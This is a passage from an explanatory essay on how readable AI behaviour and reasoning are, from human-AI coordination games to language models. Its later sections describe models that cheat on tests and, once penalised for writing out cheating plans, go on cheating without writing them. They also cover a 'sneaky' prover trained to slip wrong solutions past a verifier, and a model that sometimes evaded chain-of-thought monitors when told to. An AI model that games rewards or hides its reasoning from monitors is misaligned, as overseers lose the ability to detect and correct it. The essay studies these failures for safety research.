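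| Model of the human | Prediction error | Share of house built after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Trained to plan for the best score | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The score-seeking models built too fast and predicted people badly. Imitation predicted individual moves best, but its small errors accumulated and left it well behind real players. Adding planning to imitation brought it close to human speed with little loss of accuracy. Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each model and tested each assistant with all eight models. Assistants trained with models that combined imitation and planning did best overall, and those trained with the score-seeking models did worst. This is some of the most direct evidence that the noisy-rationality formula can be a poor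 basis for training an assistant, at least in a game with thousands of possible moves.

Sixteen new people then built houses that the assistant had never seen. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone, with the assistant, with a version trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. Nobody told them which helper was which. They placed or broke significantly fewer blocks with the assistant than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided test). On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated its helpfulness 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert.

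A model based on five people produced an assistant that helped sixteen others, which is encouraging evidence of transfer between people. It is weaker evidence of transfer between tasks, because the game and its controls stayed the same. Players also need few shared conventions in this game. Someone who places a stone block in a corner shows that the plan has a stone block there, whatever code she has in mind, whereas a button press alone doesn't show what it means.

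### Learning a convention while using it

Players who meet repeatedly can learn each other's code, but in the button game they need to see the score to do so. A person who uses the crossed code presses each button as often as one who uses the matched code, so a robot that sees only her presses can never tell which code she is using.

Two players who can both see the score may never settle on the same code if both react to it. If they start with opposite codes and both switch after every failure, their codes will stay opposite and they will fail every round. If the person keeps her code and only the robot tries the other object after a failure, the robot makes at most one mistake for each button.

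Ananthakrishnan and colleagues build their July 2026 algorithms on this division of labour. The human's algorithm plans a strategy for both players, as if she controlled the assistant too, and then plays her half. They designed it to change plans rarely, partly by reusing the same random numbers from round to round so that chance alone does not cause a switch. For each human action, the assistant's algorithm keeps a separate record of which response has worked, and it adjusts when the best response changes.

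The researchers prove that the players' total shortfall is at most the shortfall of the human's joint plan, plus the assistant's loss from following her changes of plan, plus a small allowance for the chance that she switches more often than expected. Over T rounds, she changes plans about √T times, or about 100 times in 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. An assistant following p changes loses about √(T × p). Setting p = √T gives the T^(3/4) rate that the players can guarantee without prior agreement.

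If they share a code in advance, she can announce each new plan with a short string of actions, and the assistant can switch at once instead of experimenting. This lowers the rate to √T. Halving the guaranteed average shortfall per round then takes four times as many rounds, compared with sixteen times as many without the code.

The assistant's half of the scheme is practical, because it needs to know only its own actions and the score. A person could not carry out the human's half, which involves planning for both sides after every round, but she could still follow the general advice to keep her signals steady while the assistant learns them. The proofs also require that her sequence of preferences does not depend on what the assistant does, so they would not cover someone whose preferences change because of the help she gets.

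### A test with strangers

To find out whether people and AI systems settle on the same signals, researchers would need to pair people with assistants they have never used, and whose designers have never watched them use. One assistant could be trained by self-play, another by off-belief learning, and a third against a model of other people. A fourth could start with no signalling code and learn from the score. Half of the tasks should use signals with an obvious meaning, such as coloured buttons, and half should use signals without one, such as unfamiliar symbols.

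The first round matters most, because success in later rounds could come from learning. If people do well in the first round only with the coloured buttons, they are relying on focal points, and designers should build those into the assistant. After each signal, the researchers should also ask the person what she thinks the assistant believes, and compare her answer with its actual belief. If she wrongly thinks it has understood, she needs better feedback, but if she knows it has misunderstood and repeats the same signal, she has a different convention.

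After about twenty rounds, each person should switch to a new assistant. Some would get a fresh copy of the assistant they had, and others would get a different kind. If people succeed immediately with the fresh copy but fail with the different kind, they have learned the first assistant's private code. If they succeed with both, their signals probably rest on something that people and machines can each work out independently.

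## Does legibility carry over to language models?

When a robot arm reaches for one of two boxes, a designer can write its objective as a single parameter, but nobody can write down a language model's objective that way. Developers train the model to predict text and then reward it for good answers. Whatever it comes to pursue results from that training and is spread across billions of numerical weights. People also have different evidence about the model's objective. They read its answers, the reasoning it writes before answering (its "chain of thought"), and the accounts it gives of itself when asked.

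Much of the game stays the same despite this change. A reader still infers something hidden from something visible, and Bayes' rule still determines how much she can learn from the text. A sentence is evidence for one objective only if a model with another objective would have been less likely to write it. Her conclusions still depend on her assumptions about how the text was produced. Language models have an advantage over the Hanabi agents that invented private codes, because they learn from human writing and so share many conventions with their readers.

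The assumption of a shared payoff does not hold for language models, because training only approximates what people want. The cost function that made legible motion calculable does not carry over either. A robot that curves towards the wrong box travels further, but a false sentence takes little more effort than a true one, so a model's text is close to cheap talk. The observer is also harder to define, because a model writes for experts, children and other AI systems that check its work, and they may all read the same paragraph differently.

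### What "readable" can mean

Suppose an assistant recommends a laptop and explains that it compared three machines on price, battery life and weight. The explanation can have any of three properties:

| Property | What it means for the laptop |
|---|---|
| Easy to follow | The buyer can check the comparison and find any mistake in it |
| True to the process | The comparison led the assistant to its choice, and it did not make up the comparison afterwards |
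| Informative about the objective | An assistant that wanted to sell the dearest machine would probably have written something else |

An assistant that picks the first laptop on the list can still write a flawless comparison afterwards. A rough note about commission would be hard to follow but would reveal a lot about the assistant's objective. A comparison can also be clear and genuine without showing whether the assistant aims to serve the buyer or earn commission, if the most expensive laptop is also the best one for the buyer.

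Roboticists who write about legible motion mean the third property. Researchers who work on language models often mean the first.

### Training a model to write solutions that others can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained models from the GPT-4 family to solve school maths word problems. They first rewarded a model only for reaching the right answer. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when they checked these solutions, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

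The researchers' alternative was a game between a large model, the prover, and a verifier trained with about a thousandth of the computing power. Each round went as follows:

1. The researchers trained the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using a balanced set of both.
2. They told the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful prover earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and a sneaky one for incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly.
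3. They added the prover's new solutions to the training data and trained a fresh verifier for the next round.

In the ideal outcome, the helpful prover always writes correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and no prover of the same kind can make the verifier accept an incorrect one. Kirchner and colleagues prove that this outcome corresponds to an equilibrium of the game in which the verifier commits to its strategy first. The proof allows any possible prover, so it does not guarantee that training real networks will reach this outcome.

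One of the published examples shows how the sneaky prover changed between rounds. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. In the third, it made Shawna five times as old as Aliya, did the rest of the arithmetic correctly, and got 75. A reader can see the first mistake without reading the question, but has to compare the solution with the question to find the second.

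To see whether people benefited, the researchers gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected almost 16,000 judgements. Half the solutions were correct, so accepting all of them would have given 50% accuracy. The contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as its training went on. By the end, they judged these solutions as well as those of the starting model, which had learned from human-written maths.

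The helpful prover solved many more problems than the starting model, but it improved only half as much as a model rewarded for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". They think they may have overestimated it, because the same text served as both the model's working and its explanation.

The verifier here serves as an observer model, and the researchers were surprised that training against it helped real people. Modelled viewers were a less reliable guide in the driving study. But the maths problems were easy and had known answers and fairly standard solutions. The verifier also had to be the right size. Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, although better settings might have fixed both problems.

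The researchers also report that people found the sneaky prover's later solutions harder to judge. This finding comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness could explain it.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, a 2026 follow-up, trains a solver only for correctness, then trains a separate "translator" model to turn the solver's solutions into a form that a weaker system can check. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested something similar. This seems reasonable for maths problems, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on which model wrote it. It would not help someone who wants to know what the solver is pursuing, because the translator writes the text they read.

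### Why rewarding the reasoning can make it less informative

A model's written reasoning can show what it is trying to do. In 2025, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4o to monitor another model's reasoning during training. According to The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private*, the monitored model often wrote that it planned to get around a test instead of doing the work. GPT-4o caught more cheating when it could read the reasoning as well as the actions. But when the researchers penalised the model for writing such plans, it stopped writing them and kept cheating.

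For example, suppose cheating on a task earns a model 3 points more than doing it honestly. Writing out a plan to cheat helps the model carry it out, so leaving the plan unwritten loses the model 1 point on an easy task and 5 on a hard one. A grader subtracts 4 points for any written plan to cheat.

| What the model does | Easy task, no penalty | Easy task, penalty | Hard task, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
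| Cheats and writes the plan | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Cheats without writing it | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Works honestly | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty works on the hard task because the model can't cheat successfully without writing down its plan. On the easy task, the penalty changes only what the model writes. Training strengthens whichever behaviour scores higher, whether that is honesty or silence.

The monitor then becomes less informative, and its output doesn't reveal the change. Suppose the model cheats in 10% of runs and writes out its plan to cheat in 80% of those runs and in no others. The monitor flags 8% of runs, and about 2% of the runs it passes involve cheating. Now suppose that after the penalty the model cheats as often but writes out its plan in only 5% of the runs where it cheats. The monitor flags 0.5% of runs, and 9.5% of those it passes involve cheating. Cheating seems to have nearly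 disappeared, but a run that passes is now almost as likely to involve cheating as a run picked at random.

Developers therefore try not to reward the reasoning at all. OpenAI stated in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that its automated graders do not see the reasoning during reinforcement learning. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines a case in which graders did see the reasoning, by accident, during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI argued that this had not made the models harder to monitor, and the reviewer mostly agreed. The 2025 researchers deliberately penalised particular thoughts, so their result doesn't mean that reasoning becomes harder to monitor whenever graders see it.

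Prover-verifier training deliberately breaks the same rule by rewarding the prover for how its reasoning looks to the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of pressure could encourage a model to hide its intentions. A developer who wants both benefits could reward only a separate explanation, not the reasoning itself, as the translator method does.

However, reasoning can become unreadable even when it isn't graded. In the first maths experiment, the researchers rewarded only correct answers, and the solutions became unintelligible.

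### What happened to written reasoning in 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines "monitorability" as how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Monitorability combines the second and third properties, because the reasoning has to reflect what the model is doing and reveal when it is doing something wrong.

In March 2026 there was encouraging evidence that language models would probably struggle to disguise their reasoning, because most could rarely change it on request. Researchers from three universities and OpenAI had asked more than 13 models to follow instructions about their own reasoning, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". One model noticed that it had used a forbidden word, then used it four more times. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own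 reasoning*, most models succeeded less than 10% of the time, although they followed such instructions in their final answers 38% to 69% of the time.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, reversed this. For reasoning of between 750 and 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives these success rates:

| Model | Changed its reasoning as instructed |
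|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

A model's control over its reasoning is only a warning sign, because the model might not use it to mislead anyone. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, describes an OpenAI study in which models with more control were, in some tests, no better at evading monitors.

But OpenAI also measured monitorability more directly, and it was lower for Astra than for Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text and concludes that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the invented example, where the model could do without a written plan only on the easy task.

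OpenAI stresses that its findings about evasion come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade. But *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) as also finding a decrease in OpenAI's standard evaluations. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the system card calls the drop "substantial" and finds it across most output lengths.

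OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors raised about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour for Astra as for Sol. Astra may well behave better, but if the flags depend partly on the model's reasoning, a model that misbehaves as often as Sol and reveals it half as often would produce the same figure. To distinguish these two explanations, OpenAI would need to count misbehaviour from the models' actions alone.

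According to Inc. Russia, the OpenAI study attributed the decline to models increasingly solving hard problems without writing out the steps, as well as to architecture, training methods and efforts to save computation. Earlier OpenAI work had found that a fairly small model with long reasoning can sometimes match a more powerful one with short reasoning. The small model is easier to monitor but uses more computation. This extra computation is a second legibility tax, distinct from lost accuracy.

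Architecture affects legibility because some designs let a model do more of its work before it writes anything. Astra uses a "looped" design, which passes information through the same layers of the network repeatedly. The experts Fortune (2026) interviewed feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning, though they did not claim that it necessarily made Astra harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI's effects, called for an industry standard on monitorability.

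OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree to limit their models' capabilities until they can monitor them better. One milestone would be a successor to monitors that read the chain of thought, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He also expects present methods of checking alignment to get worse. The chain of thought, the most direct source of evidence about a language model's objective, may therefore be useful only temporarily.

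### Models that explain themselves to a particular reader

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a model should teach people about itself, whereas a monitor reads reasoning that the model did not write for the monitor. Interpretability researchers usually inspect a model's internal parts. In "agentic" interpretability, the model talks with the user, builds a picture of what she knows and misunderstands, and uses it to help her understand the model better.

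This is the same idea as the robot tutor that tests its viewer, but with language instead of demonstrations. Kim and colleagues imagine a chess program explaining a strategy that no human has discovered. The program would infer that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, and would set puzzles just beyond what she can solve alone. Unlike viewers of the driving examples, she could ask questions.

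Kim and colleagues recognise that nobody can directly measure a person's understanding of a model, so they suggest testing whether she can predict the model. Let f(x, y) be some property of an input x and an output y, such as whether the model would rate y as a good response to x. She talks with the model about the property and guesses its value for new cases, and the researcher compares her guesses with the true values. For example, she might learn that the model gives flowery responses higher ratings, and then predict its ratings more accurately.

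This is a position paper and reports no experiments. It raises the difficulty that models often do not know why they behave as they do, just as fluent speakers often can't state the grammar of their own language. A model's explanation could therefore be easy to follow and tailored to the listener but misdescribe the process behind its behaviour. Kim and colleagues hope that the person and the model can discover the reasons together, with the person posing hypothetical cases and the model answering them. Those answers are behaviour, so they count as evidence even when the model's explanation of itself is wrong.

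The proposal also relies on the model's cooperation. A model that knows what its user believes can correct her mistake or exploit it. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting the model's internals when the stakes are high and the model might be deceptive. They also suggest combining the methods. Researchers would alter parts of the network while the model explains what has changed, and would look for contradictions between its explanation and the actual changes.

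To test whether a model adapts to its reader, researchers could give two groups different false beliefs about it, such as that it always prefers short answers or that it always prefers formal ones. The model would talk with a person from each group and write each of them a summary. Half the people in each group would then get the summary written for their own group, and the other half would get the one written for the other group. If people predict the model's behavior better with their own group's summary, the model has adapted to what they believe. If both summaries work equally well, the model may be good at explaining, but it isn't adapting to its reader.

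Kim and colleagues suggest that language models could stand in for people in early tests, because studies with people are expensive and hard to repeat. The maths experiment partly supports this, since training against a small verifier helped people too. But a simulated reader may not make the human mistakes that the explanation has to correct.

### What people conclude from a model's answers

Most users never read a model's reasoning or ask it to explain itself. They see some answers and decide what else to trust it with. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this step the human generalization function, which describes where people expect a model to succeed next based on what it got right or wrong. They collected 19,000 examples of these judgements across 79 tasks from two standard benchmarks.

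People's judgements followed patterns consistent enough for a program to predict them, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to base an observer model on data instead of assuming noisy rationality. Vafa and colleagues also found that more capable models can do worse on the tasks people choose to give them, especially when mistakes have serious consequences.

In an invented case where that happens, half of a user's tasks look easy and half look hard. She has seen the weaker model fail at hard tasks, so she gives it only easy ones. She has seen the stronger model succeed at hard tasks and assumes it can do the easy ones too, although it has an odd weakness there. A correct answer earns 1 point, and a task she keeps for herself earns nothing.

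| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on easy-looking tasks | 95% | 85% |
| Accuracy on hard-looking tasks | 30% | 99% |
| Tasks she gives it | Easy-looking | All |
| Accuracy on the tasks she gives it | 95% | 92% |
| Average points per task if a mistake loses 1 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Average points per task if a mistake loses 9 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The stronger model is far better overall, and it is also more useful when mistakes matter little. When mistakes matter a lot, a user does better with the weaker model because she knows where it fails. Her mistake is to over-generalise, as in the driving study.

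Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, which was in the study, but higher accuracy alone doesn't solve this problem. A model that fails rarely and in unexpected places gives people few chances to learn where it fails. The study also concerns models' abilities, not their objectives. A person who sees a wrong answer often can't tell from the answer alone whether the model couldn't do the task or was pursuing something else.

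### Training models whose objectives are known

Nobody knows a commercial model's objective for certain, so nobody can check a reader's conclusion about it. Researchers could make such conclusions checkable by training several copies of one model towards different objectives that they choose. One shopping assistant might look for the best laptop for the buyer, another might favour the most expensive, a third might favour a particular brand, and a fourth might favour whatever the buyer already seems to like. On many requests, all four would recommend the same laptop.

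Readers would then see the answers alone, the answers with the written reasoning, or the answers with a conversation in which the model explains itself. They would say how likely they think each objective is, and predict what the model will recommend where the objectives conflict. For a model whose true objective is θ*, the value of the extra text is:

Gain = average of log₂ P(θ* | answers and text) − average of log₂ P(θ* | answers)

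If readers typically give the true objective a probability of 40% from the answers alone and 80% after reading the reasoning, the reasoning adds one bit of information. A negative gain would mean that the reasoning misled them. The readers should include both people and AI monitors, since a monitor may pick up signs that people miss.

The other two properties need separate measurements. Researchers can test how easy the text is to follow by planting errors in it and counting how many of them readers find in a fixed time. They can test whether it is true to the process by changing a step in the reasoning and letting the model continue. If the text gives battery life as the deciding reason for recommending a laptop, but the model still recommends that laptop after researchers reverse the battery figures, the stated reason was probably false.

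The researchers should train some copies with graders that reward clear, well-intentioned reasoning, and others with graders that see only the answers. If rewarding the reasoning does damage, the first group's text should be easier to follow but have a smaller gain. A model may write more openly about an objective its trainers gave it on purpose than about one it picked up by accident, so some of the objectives should come from a flawed reward, such as a sales bonus the designers forgot to remove.
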